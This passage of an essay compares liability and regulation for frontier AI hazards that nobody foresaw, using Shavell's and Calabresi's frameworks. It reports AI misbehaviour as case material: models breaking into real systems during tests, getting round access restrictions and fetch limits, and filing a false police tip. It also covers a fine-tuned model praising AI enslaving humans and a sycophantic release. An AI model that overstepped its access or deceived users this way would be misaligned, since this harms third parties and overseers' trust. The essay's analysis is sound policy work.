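# Choosing between liability and regulation when AI hazards are unknown to everyone

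## How knowledge decides between liability and regulation

Liability and regulation are the two main legal means of controlling activities that can injure other people. Liability is the duty to pay for harm after it happens, and victims enforce it through lawsuits. Regulation means public rules that apply before any harm occurs, such as required tests, standards or licences. Many activities are subject to both. For example, inspectors check a chemical plant's valves, and the neighbours can sue if a valve fails.

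When economists and legal scholars compare liability with regulation, their conclusions depend heavily on who knows what about the hazard. The usual case for liability is that a firm understands the dangers of its own business better than any official could, so the state can let the firm choose its precautions as long as it pays for any damage it causes. This reasoning is harder to apply to frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, because a developer may know no more than anyone else about what a new model might do.

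### Strict liability, negligence and the Hand formula

Liability comes in two basic forms. Under strict liability, whoever causes a harm pays for it, however careful they were. Under negligence, they pay only if reasonable care would have prevented the harm. Negligence is the dominant rule, according to *Liability for Accidents* by the Harvard economist Shavell (2005), and courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives. *Your AI Breaks It?*, by the law professor Weil, illustrates strict liability with a neighbour whose dynamite hits you with rubble or whose pet tiger bites off your hand. The neighbour owes you compensation in both cases, even after taking reasonable precautions. Weil would apply the same rule to frontier AI.

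The best-known test of reasonable care comes from an American appeals court. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Hand (1947) had to decide whether the owner of a barge was partly to blame for its sinking. The barge had broken loose from a Manhattan pier in January 1944 and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it. Two nearby tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak because the attendant had gone ashore the evening before. Hand reasoned that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge breaks away (P), the loss if it does (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is liable when B is less than P multiplied by L.

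Suppose a watchman costs $500 and removes a 1% chance of a $100,000 loss. The expected loss (P times L) is $1,000, so an owner who doesn't hire the watchman is negligent. If the chance were 0.3%, the expected loss would be only $300, and the owner would not be negligent for leaving the barge unattended.

The answer reverses depending on P, so someone has to judge how large P is. Hand put no numbers on the three quantities, but he could draw on more than a dozen earlier decisions about moored vessels, the oldest from 1843, and he knew that wartime crews were constantly moving barges in that part of the harbour. He concluded that careless handling of the mooring lines was "not beyond reasonable expectation", and the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. A court judging a new kind of AI system would have no such cases to draw on.

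In theory, strict liability and negligence produce the same amount of care. Shavell writes x for spending on care, p(x) for the probability of an accident given that care, and h for the harm. The cost to society is x + p(x)h. Under strict liability, the firm bears this whole cost, so it picks the x that minimizes it. Under negligence, the court works out the same x and sets it as due care, and the firm complies because falling short would cost it more.

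A court applying strict liability only has to measure the harm, while a court applying negligence must also calculate the right level of care and find out what the firm did. Negligence also gives a careful firm no reason to do less of a dangerous activity, because the firm doesn't pay for accidents that happen despite its care.

### Shavell's four determinants

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) sets out the standard framework for choosing between liability and regulation. In it, the choice depends on four factors: differences between what the state and private parties know about the risk, whether injurers might be unable to pay in full, whether they might escape suit, and administrative costs.

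Liability gives a firm little reason to worry about damage that exceeds its assets, and dam collapses and hotel fires are typical cases. Liability is also weaker when the firm might not be sued. A patient with lung cancer may never learn whether the cause was the workplace, medical x-rays or nothing in particular, and some harms are spread across so many people that no victim has enough reason to sue. Neither problem affects rules that apply before harm occurs.

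Administrative costs usually favour liability, because courts spend money only when somebody gets hurt, while inspectors also have to check firms that will never hurt anyone. Shavell (2012) later modelled this advantage and concluded that since courts examine so few cases, they should tend to examine each in more detail than a regulator would. Regulation can cost less when compliance is easy to check, as with the height of a smokestack, or when harm is widespread, as with pollution that reaches millions of people and could lead to a very large number of lawsuits.

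Together, these considerations fit the law fairly well. If you fell a tree and it lands on your neighbour's garage, you know far more about the tree than any agency does, the damage is modest, and everyone can see who did it. The law leaves such accidents mostly to liability. Hazards to health and the environment tend to have the opposite features, and the state regulates them heavily. Shavell claims only a rough fit and grants that interest groups also shape what gets regulated.

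### One standard for unlike firms

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, illustrates the argument from knowledge with a numerical example. Many firms could each cause one kind of accident, and the harm would be anywhere from $10,000 to $100,000, depending on the firm. Each firm knows its own figure, but the regulator knows only that the figures are spread evenly across that range.

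A regulator who cannot tell firms apart has to hold them all to one standard. In Shavell's example, the best single standard is $86.12 of care, the right amount for the average firm, whose accident would do $55,000 of harm. That is too much or too little for nearly every other firm. The example's accident curve implies that the least dangerous firm should spend about $69 and the most dangerous about $92, so the standard makes the first spend about $17 too much and lets the second spend about $6 too little.

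Suppose strict liability replaces the standard, and assume for now that victims always sue and firms can always pay. Each firm then weighs the harm it would cause against its spending on precautions, and chooses the right level of spending without anyone having to inform the regulator. This informational advantage belongs more to strict liability than to negligence, because a court that sets due care needs much the same knowledge as a regulator that sets a standard.

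The kind of ignorance matters. Shavell's regulator knows what the accident is, how its probability falls with spending, and how much harm it can do. It lacks only the information to tell firms apart.

Sometimes the state knows more than the firms, for instance where judging a risk takes epidemiological or ecological expertise. Shavell extends the model to cover this case by dividing harm into two parts. The first is known only to the firm. The second is common to all firms and known only to the regulator, who cannot easily explain it to them. Under liability, firms act on their best guess about the second part. If it is much larger than they guessed, they take too little care, which strengthens the case for regulation.

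### Using both tools at once

Regulation goes wrong because the regulator cannot tell firms apart, while liability goes wrong because some firms are not sued or cannot pay. In Shavell's model of liability, a firm acts as though the harm were no larger than its assets, multiplied by the chance of being sued. If a firm would do $100,000 of harm, has $60,000 in assets and faces a 50% chance of being sued, it takes the level of care appropriate for a firm that would do $30,000 of harm.

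Which tool does better alone depends on the size of this discount. Shavell works through three cases, and also asks what minimum standard the regulator should set if firms must meet it and still face liability.

| Firms' assets and chance of suit | Better single tool | Best standard alongside liability | Firms that the standard affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | Liability | $70 | Those that would do less than about $13,000 of harm |
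| $70,000 and 65% | Liability | $76 | Those that would do less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 and 50% | Regulation | $86.12 | All |

In the top two rows, the joint standard is well below $86.12. The more dangerous firms already spend more than the minimum for fear of being sued, so the regulator can set the minimum to suit the remaining, safer firms and stop forcing them to overspend. Using both tools works better here than using either alone. In the bottom row, the threat of suit is so weak that no firm would spend more than the standard requires, so liability adds nothing. At the other extreme, if victims always sued and firms could always pay, liability alone would be enough.

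The same logic holds when the regulator knows something the firms don't. In Shavell's example, the common part of the harm is $0, $10,000 or $20,000. Only the regulator knows which, so the firms assume the average. With assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of suit, liability alone still does better than regulation alone at each of the three values. But the best standard to combine with liability depends on what the regulator knows. It is $81 when the common part is $20,000 and $70 when it is $10,000. When the common part is zero, the regulator should set no standard, because the firms are already more careful than they need to be.

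### When nobody knows

In both versions of the model, someone knows each relevant fact. The firm knows its own circumstances, and in the extension the regulator knows the rest. Neither version covers shared ignorance, where the developer, regulator, users and potential victims are all unaware of a hazard.

If the harm also has a third part that nobody knows, and the firm and the regulator have the same evidence about it, they should make the same guess. Comparing their knowledge of that hazard then seems to favour neither liability nor regulation, though the firm may still know more about other things, such as how it built the model and what a given test would cost. The two may not even be able to make a common guess. Under Knightian uncertainty, people can list the possible outcomes but cannot justify any probabilities for them, so there is no probability (P) to put into Hand's formula.

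One response is to decide based on the other determinants, as *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards* (2021) roughly does. The article argues that if AI systems develop in ways their designers did not intend, the people and firms behind them may be unable to pay for the resulting harm, and the question becomes how to design efficient safety regulation in advance. The point about ability to pay is fair, but it does not help a regulator decide which test to require for a hazard that nobody has thought of.

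In *Restraining ChatGPT*, Sarel analyzes the problem in terms of incentives. Scholars of law and economics study whether a rule gives people reason to acquire information, as well as whether it makes them careful, so they distinguish known from unknown risks. Sarel found in December 2023 that the European Union's proposals for AI, which combined regulation with liability, did not fit that distinction well.

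This seems the more promising direction, because what people know about a hazard can change. Shavell's model takes each party's knowledge as given, but a developer can run tests and a state can pay for research. Schwartzstein and Shleifer offer an economic argument for the state doing some of this. Courts make mistakes, and the resulting risk of unpredictable lawsuits discourages useful innovation. Society can therefore benefit from gathering some information about firms' risks beforehand, using it to set standards, and reducing or removing the liability of firms that comply. Their argument concerns courts' errors and does not assume that everyone starts out ignorant. Still, since people can acquire knowledge, it makes sense to ask which legal arrangement would lead somebody to acquire it, and what developers may do in the meantime.

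There are three main answers. The first uses liability to learn about risk. If developers must pay even for harm that nobody foresaw, they may have reason to look for it beforehand, and lawsuits may reveal facts afterwards. The second is precautionary licensing, which bans training or releasing a model until an authority is satisfied that it is safe enough. The third is adaptive regulation, in which rules are designed to gather evidence and are revised on a schedule or when set triggers are met.

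### An invented model

The following example uses invented figures to compare these answers in money. Suppose a developer has a new model worth $400m. With probability p, the model has a hazard that would do $2bn of harm. Neither the developer nor the regulator knows p. Tests costing $30m would find the hazard, if present, 60% of the time, and a fix would cost a further $100m.

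## What it means for a hazard to be unknown to everyone

A hazard can be "unknown" in several ways, and a policy that addresses one may do nothing about another. The developer may know of the danger and keep quiet, everyone may know of it but not how likely it is, or nobody may have thought of it. Shavell's framework concerns facts that somebody knows, so the first step is to separate those from facts that nobody knows.

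### Five conditions

Volkswagen knew about a hazard and hid it from regulators. The software in its diesel cars recognized official emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly until the test ended. In a case like this, policy should get the people who know about the hazard to reveal it, through disclosure duties, protection for whistleblowers and heavy damages for concealment. Outside research can also help, and road tests by university engineers did expose Volkswagen, but it is a slow way to learn what the firm's own staff already know.

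Other hazards have an agreed probability. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), Frank Knight gave the example of champagne bottles, a fairly constant share of which burst in the cellar. Producers count the breakage as a business cost, even though nobody can tell which bottle will burst next. Hand's formula works for hazards like this, insurers can price them, and the choice between liability and regulation can follow Shavell's four factors.

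Under Knightian uncertainty, people can identify a hazard but cannot assign it a probability. A regulator can still require specific precautions, such as a test for the hazard or a safeguard against it. But the regulator cannot use standard cost-benefit analysis to show that a precaution is worth its cost, and will need some rule for choosing without probabilities.

Unawareness is worse because nobody can order a test for a harm that nobody has described, and a court applying negligence will probably find that a reasonable firm would have taken no precaution against it. The remaining measures are general: watching broadly for surprises, releasing a product gradually, keeping the power to withdraw it, and deciding in advance who pays if something goes wrong.

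The last distinction, which applies to both Knightian uncertainty and unawareness, is between unknown hazards that affordable research would reveal and those it would miss. If research would reveal a hazard, the main task of policy is to get somebody to do it. Otherwise, a duty to investigate costs money and finds nothing, and policy can only limit the damage and arrange for compensation. A single product can have both kinds of hazard. The tests for the invented model in the previous section would miss a hazard 40% of the time, leaving the developer ignorant after paying for them.

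### Can probabilities run out?

In 1921, Knight and the British economist John Maynard Keynes independently argued that uncertainty differs from measurable risk. Keynes returned to the point in a 1937 article, where his examples of uncertainty included the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead. About such matters, he wrote, "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever".

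Many economists have rejected the distinction between risk and uncertainty. Milton Friedman's textbook *Price Theory* treats people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event. Sunstein (2024), a Harvard law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, sides with Knight and Keynes in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*. He thinks regulators do face hazards to which they can't assign probabilities, possibly including some from AI.

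The reply to Sunstein comes from the Bayesian tradition, which treats a probability as a person's degree of belief. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, writing in the 1920s and 1930s, measured that belief by betting. If a ticket pays $1 when a new AI model has a certain hazard, and 30 cents is the price at which you would either buy or sell it, your probability of the hazard is 30%. Your prices also have to be consistent. If you would sell that ticket for 30 cents and, for 50 cents, another that pays $1 if the model doesn't have the hazard, somebody can buy both. You then collect 80 cents and are certain to pay out $1. Anyone can name prices that avoid such a loss, so on this view a person can always assign a probability.

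Making a decision also seems to commit people to a probability, including people who say they have none in mind. Releasing the invented model without tests is worth an average of $400m minus $2bn times p, which is zero when p is 20%. An official who allows the release after comparing average gains and losses is acting as though p were below 20%, even if the official claims to have no idea what p is.

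This is a good argument, but it doesn't show that you need a single fair price to avoid a guaranteed loss. Someone who will buy the ticket only at 10 cents or less, and sell it only at 50 cents or more, is safe from the trick without settling on one probability between those figures. The philosopher Jon Elster raised a different doubt in *Explaining Technical Change* (1983). You could get a political scientist to state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but it's doubtful that anyone would act on it.

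The bigger problem for law is that people using the Bayesian method can arrive at different probabilities. Suppose one official starts by thinking p is 10% and another thinks it is 50%. The developer runs the tests and they find nothing. A clean result changes a probability of p to 0.4p / (1 − 0.6p), so the first official should now believe about 4% and the second about 29%. The first would release the model and the second would still hold it back, though neither has made a mistake. A long run of evidence would bring their estimates together, but a new kind of model has no such record.

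A court applying Hand's formula needs a probability of harm that it can hold a firm to. If reasonable people could have estimated that probability at 1% or 30%, the court has no good ground for calling a firm careless because it acted on 1%. So Knightian uncertainty is a useful category for choosing legal rules, even if the Bayesians are right that every individual could be made to reveal a probability by betting.

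Betting helps even less with unawareness, because nobody can write a ticket on an event that nobody has described. A Bayesian could offer a ticket on "some serious harm that isn't on our list", and it is sensible to have a view on how likely that is. A high price for the ticket might justify a slower release or a larger reserve of money, but a developer still wouldn't know from it which test to buy.

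### Why medicine has a list and frontier AI doesn't

In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter (2024) explains what it takes to turn this kind of ignorance into ordinary risk. Carpenter, a Harvard professor of government who has long studied how the US Food and Drug Administration decides whether to approve drugs, asks whether the agency's methods would suit AI. One difficulty is that statistical risk assessment starts from a list of things that could go wrong, called adverse events.

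A simple model from insurance shows why. The total harm over a period of time t is

X(t) = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of harmful events in that time and each Y is the cost of one event. An insurer estimates N by counting past events and estimates Y from what they cost. Both steps require the insurer to know what counts as an event.

The possible harms of a drug are usually clear. Liver damage is a standard one, because so many medicines pass through the liver. Doctors can detect it by examination, imaging or blood tests, and can compare it between patients or over time in the same patient. They also know what it tends to lead to, such as a transplant or death. Carpenter estimates that medicine took "a century or more" to reach the point where, for most drugs, people know the possible harms and can attach probabilities to them. Useful statistics became possible only after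 pharmacologists had studied and described acute poisoning in animals, then slower poisoning, then effects in patients. The possible harms of climate change are less familiar than those of drugs, but scientists can tie them to things they already measure, such as sea level.

Frontier AI has no comparable history. Carpenter distinguishes Knightian uncertainty from the deeper problem of scenarios that no person or machine has yet imagined, and thinks AI has many such scenarios even if it turns out to involve no Knightian uncertainty. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) warned that it is difficult to anticipate every route to extreme harm, and Carpenter replied that it is impossible.

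Carpenter also presents this as a problem with the axioms of probability, which seems too strong, since adding "anything else" to the list of possible outcomes satisfies them. But the practical objection still holds, because nobody can estimate how often "anything else" will happen, or how much harm it will do, from a past in which it has hardly happened. People are also tempted to assume that the worst event on record is the worst possible, which Carpenter, following the essayist Nassim Taleb, calls the Lucretius problem.

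People have begun to compile records of AI events. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor that sorts them into incidents and hazards. One entry, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), covers cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into the real systems of three organizations. An entry like this adds a kind of event to the list, but readers can't work out how often it happens because the entry doesn't include the number of tests that passed without trouble.

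Anthropic could calculate the rate of break-ins from its own logs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of the 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet led to break-ins, or about one in 23,500. But this rate is for certain models in certain tests, and nobody knows how well it would carry over to the next model.

Carpenter proposes building the list before the events happen, by a method he calls "speculative pathology". Experts and AI systems would write detailed accounts of harms that haven't happened yet, much as armed forces do in war games. He sensibly warns that a horrifying story does not by itself justify the strictest rule. Describing a harm turns unawareness into Knightian uncertainty, which lets a regulator ask for a test, but it doesn't provide the probability of the harm.

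### Emergent misalignment

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) gives the clearest AI example of a hazard that nobody had imagined. Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, further training (fine-tuning) on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant's answer contained a security flaw that it didn't mention. They then asked the model about matters unrelated to programming.

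On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. It argued that AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice and expressed admiration for Nazi leaders. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The researchers also trained a version on the same flawed code, but with requests that asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. That version did not become misaligned, so the flawed code alone can't explain the change. It seems to matter that the assistant was deceiving the user.

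The researchers had found the effect by accident. Before publishing, they showed other AI researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. Those researchers found the real results highly surprising, particularly the hostility to humans and the praise of Nazis. Judging a result that someone else has described is easier than thinking of it unaided. Since specialists were surprised even when the results were described to them, probably few would have thought of them on their own.

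Yet the experiment was cheap. It needed a modest set of examples, a fine-tuning service that OpenAI sold to the public, and a few questions. The hazard was unknown because nobody had thought to look for it, even though affordable research could reveal it. Strict liability might make a developer spend more on looking for hazards, but it is difficult to see how the developer would have known to look here. The hazard was found because many outsiders had the chance to try odd things.

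### The sycophantic GPT-4o

Two months later, OpenAI had a different kind of problem with the same model. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger or impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

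The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, the company's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the evaluations OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model did not include one for sycophancy, and it released the update on the basis of the favourable results.

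Researchers had already named and measured this hazard. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found sycophancy in five leading AI assistants and showed that people sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one. So OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy and had some reason to expect that thumbs-up data would encourage it. Nobody could have given a precise probability, but a required test would have been easy to specify, and a court could fairly ask whether a reasonable developer would have run one. Treating the hazard as unknown would excuse the developer too easily.

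### A false tip to the police

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed four less serious kinds of surprising behaviour in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on fetching pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

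Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Anthropic had a model called Claude Haiku 4.5 inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia, the model used a police form to submit an invented tip about a person seen nearby. The police system marked the tip as spam. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't ruled out submitting forms.

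Somebody at Anthropic had plainly thought about a model doing unwanted things on real websites, since most of the instructions guard against that, but nobody seems to have thought of a false murder tip. Whether a hazard counts as imagined depends on how broadly you describe it. A description as broad as "the model does something harmful online" covers almost anything, but it is too vague for an engineer to know what to block. A useful test of unawareness is therefore whether anybody had described the hazard specifically enough to act on it. By that test, Anthropic was aware of the danger from logins and purchases but missed the one from forms.

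### A feared hazard that didn't show

One of the most discussed dangers of AI is that it might help someone without training make a biological weapon. Everybody can name this hazard, but estimates of its likelihood are little more than opinion, which makes it a pure case of Knightian uncertainty. AI models do well on written biology tests, but those tests don't show whether a beginner could do the work in a laboratory with a model's help.

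Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work in biology. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with help from either AI models or the internet alone. Participants attempted five tasks that together stood in for the process of producing a virus from genetic material. The main measure was the share of participants who completed the core set of tasks, which was 5.2% in the AI group and 6.6% in the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant.

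The result is only partly reassuring. About nine people in total completed the core tasks, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. On growing cells, for example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI help made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI help slightly reducing the chance of success or more than doubling it. The study also used models from mid-2025, which were well behind those available by the end of 2026.

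Still, the trial replaced opinion with an estimated range, which argument had not done. It also shows that whether affordable research would reveal a hazard is a matter of degree. A trial with 153 people and a laboratory costs far more than asking a fine-tuned model eight questions, it gives a less precise answer, and somebody would have to repeat it as models improve.

### How evenly the ignorance is spread

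None of these four cases clearly involves a developer that knew the answer and hid it. But developers and outsiders were not equally able to find out. Betley and colleagues discovered something about OpenAI's own model that, as far as anyone has reported, OpenAI didn't know. Anthropic was better placed than outsiders to discover its incidents, because the evidence was in records that outsiders could not see.

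The cybersecurity break-ins illustrate this best. Neither Anthropic nor the outside company that built the tests had noticed that the machines were connected to the internet. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed nothing either. At that point nobody involved had known about the hazard, yet Anthropic had held the transcripts of the earliest break-ins for months and was the only one able to search them.

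A company can fail to find evidence of a hazard in its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first search missed a batch of transcripts. In August the company found a fourth break-in in that batch, dating from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as severe. It makes sense to distinguish evidence that a firm holds but hasn't examined from facts that it hides. A duty to disclose known facts wouldn't have helped here because the company hadn't yet found the break-in, but a duty to search the records might have.

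The fullest look at what a developer knows comes from METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR studied how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. If models do much of the work of building their successors, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone is ready for them. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that Anthropic's February report on this risk did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its models, and METR thought the survey's sample size, questions and framing made it weak evidence about the overall risk. The developer therefore had weaker private grounds for confidence than an outsider might have supposed.

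Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

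METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That is a respectable reason, and the redactions may even serve safety, but everyone else has to take the estimate on trust.

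The public and private versions of Anthropic's August report differed. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the public version said AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two, so the public version gave a firmer answer than the company had. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

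Full access apparently would not have settled the matter. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together. Although Anthropic had much more evidence than the public, it was only a little more certain. A handful of METR's staff caught up with the developer in eleven weeks, so a regulator with the same access would also catch up quickly, but it would then share the developer's uncertainty about what the evidence meant.

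## The cheapest cost avoider and the best decider

A regulator may be able to learn most of what a developer knows within a few months, and both may then still be unsure what the evidence means. If so, what each knows now is a poor guide to which of them should be responsible for a hazard. Another way to decide is to ask who could reduce the harm at the lowest cost.

Guido Calabresi, a Yale law professor who later became a judge, developed this idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). As *Risk, Courts, and Agencies* notes, he took it as axiomatic that accident law exists mainly to reduce the sum of the costs of accidents and the costs of avoiding them. A town could prevent every car accident by banning cars, but the cost of avoiding accidents that way would be enormous.

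The cheapest cost avoider is the party that can lower this total most cheaply. Calabresi defined it with an imaginary bribe. Suppose the law picks somebody arbitrarily and makes them pay for all accidents of one kind. That person would pay others to behave more safely, as long as the payments cost less than the accidents they prevent. The cheapest cost avoider is the party most worth bribing.

If a hospital had to pay for every mistake made by an AI model that drafts prescriptions, it could pay its doctors to check each draft twice, pay patients to query their doses, or pay the developer to retrain the model. If retraining gives the best value, the developer is the cheapest cost avoider. In practice, such bargains are often too expensive to arrange, and a driver and a pedestrian can't make one before they collide. The law can get a similar result by charging the cost of accidents to the party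 that would have been paid to prevent them.

### A $100 accident

In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), Calabresi and Hirschoff asked how well Hand's formula identifies the cheapest cost avoider. Suppose an accident would cost $100, and the injurer could prevent it for $5 or the victim for $50. Each precaution costs less than the accident, so under Hand's formula both parties are negligent if neither prevents it.

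Under the traditional rule of contributory negligence, a negligent victim collects nothing, even from a negligent injurer. An injurer who knows this can skip the $5 precaution, leaving the victim to either spend $50 on prevention or bear the loss from the accident. A sensible victim spends the $50, which prevents the accident but costs $45 more than necessary.

Abolishing the defence creates the opposite problem. If the victim is the one who could prevent the accident for $5, they have no reason to, because the negligent injurer will pay anyway. A court could solve both problems by rejecting a victim's claim only when the victim's precaution was the cheaper one, but it would have to know what both precautions cost.

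Calabresi and Hirschoff also reversed the formula so that injurers pay for accidents unless the victim alone could have prevented them at a reasonable cost. If everyone had perfect foresight, the reversed rule would prevent the same accidents as the original, and would differ only in making injurers, instead of victims, bear the cost of accidents not worth preventing. An all-knowing safety agency that ordered the right precautions would do equally well. The choice between rules therefore depends on how each works when people and courts know much less.

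### Choosing who decides

Under Calabresi and Hirschoff's proposed test, the court asks only which party was better placed to do the cost-benefit analysis and act on the result, rather than doing the analysis itself. That party, the best decider, bears the loss whether or not it behaved reasonably.

They thought this question would usually be easier, because a court can see who was better informed about the risks and alternatives without putting a price on them. Sometimes that person is the victim, who then bears the loss. A baseball fan who sits in a stand without a protective screen can judge whether the view is worth the risk of being hit by a ball, and a zoologist who enters a tiger's cage can judge whether studying the animal is worth the danger. The court doesn't need to decide whether either choice was sensible.

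Their most useful example for AI is a product that causes one user in a million to lose a leg. A warning does little good, because users can't tell whether they are the one in a million. The manufacturer can't tell either, but it is the best decider because it can do research that might produce a safer product or a test that identifies the vulnerable users, and it can compare the cost of that research with the cost of the injuries.

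If the manufacturer sells a reliable test with the product, the best decider may change. When the product is a cosmetic with close substitutes, users who test positive can buy something else, so they become the best deciders. When it is the only drug that would save the user's life, knowing about the risk doesn't help, and the manufacturer is still the best decider because it can look for a safer alternative. Calabresi and Hirschoff accept that charging the manufacturer might eventually leave too few drug companies, but they would rather subsidize the companies than excuse them from paying.

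### When the best analyst can't act

The party that can best weigh the costs may be unable to do anything about them. Calabresi and Hirschoff raise this problem in a footnote and conclude that the court must then compare the parties' advantages. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa 2007) points out that the legal scholar Stephen Gilles later used two separate tests, one for who can best analyze the costs and one for who can best act on them. With emergent misalignment, outside researchers did the analysis, but only OpenAI could change its model.

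The invented model shows what such a comparison involves. The developer's tests cost $30m and its fix costs $100m. Suppose a large deployer, meaning a company that builds the model into its own products, could run equally good tests for $20m because it already employs the right specialists. It can't retrain the model, though, and would have to spend $300m on safeguards around it. The chance of finding a hazard is 0.6p, so the expected costs in millions of dollars are:

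| Arrangement | Expected cost of testing and fixing |
|---|---|
| Developer tests and fixes | 30 + 60p |
| Deployer tests and adds safeguards | 20 + 180p |
| Deployer tests and developer fixes | 20 + 60p |

The tests miss the same hazards in each case, so the harm from those hazards doesn't affect the comparison. If one party has to do everything, the developer is cheaper when p is above about 8.3% and the deployer is cheaper below that. A court would need to know p to choose between them, and nobody knows p.

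Sharing the work is cheapest for any p above zero, and the companies can arrange this by contract. A liable developer can pay the deployer to run the tests. A liable deployer could pay the developer for the fix, but it would have to bargain with the only firm able to make it. When it is unclear who should be liable, this favours putting liability on the party that can act, because it is easier to buy analysis than the power to retrain another company's model.

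### The argument from shared ignorance

The best-decider test bears directly on the main argument against relying on liability for unknown AI hazards. That argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Liability's advantage over regulation comes from the injurer's better knowledge of the risk.
2. The developer of a frontier model has no better knowledge of a novel hazard than the state has.
3. Therefore, liability has no advantage over regulation for novel hazards.

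The conclusion goes slightly too far even if both premises are true, because knowledge is only one of Shavell's four factors. If liability loses its advantage from knowledge, that alone doesn't make regulation better. The choice then depends on the other three factors, and one of them, administrative costs, usually still favours liability.

The premise about developers' ignorance is roughly right for hazards nobody has imagined, but less accurate for hazards that have left traces in a developer's records, as the break-ins by Anthropic's models did, because the developer can search those records and the state can't.

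This points to a weakness in the premise about where liability's advantage comes from. Shavell's model takes firms' knowledge as given, whereas Calabresi and Hirschoff ask who can find out and act. In their example, a manufacturer at first knows no more than its customers about who will lose a leg, but they would still make it bear the loss because it can do the research. If that is right, a developer's ignorance today isn't enough to defeat the case for making it liable. An opponent would also have to show that the developer is no better than others at learning about the hazard.

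The reply is limited, however, because everyone in the drug example knows that the product can cause people to lose a leg, and even how often. They lack only a way to prevent it. The example carries over fairly well to Knightian uncertainty, because a developer can pay for research on a hazard that it can name, but it carries over badly to unawareness, where the developer can't name the hazard.

*Or Should Have Known*, an essay on foreseeability in law and economics, uses the Austrian school's term "sheer ignorance" for the condition of people who are unaware of some of what they don't know. Someone who knows about a gap in their knowledge can decide how much to spend on filling it, but someone in sheer ignorance can't search for the missing fact because they don't know it is missing. The essay also argues that a duty to take care presupposes a duty to know, since nobody can deliberately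 avoid a harm without some idea of what leads to it.

OpenAI had no obvious advantage in thinking of emergent misalignment, so for a hazard like that the developer is the best decider only in a limited sense. It can act fastest once somebody describes the problem, and it can pay people to explore its model without telling them what to look for. Such open-ended exploration has some value, but its benefits are very hard to estimate, and the best decider is supposed to be good at weighing costs against benefits.

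### Five candidates

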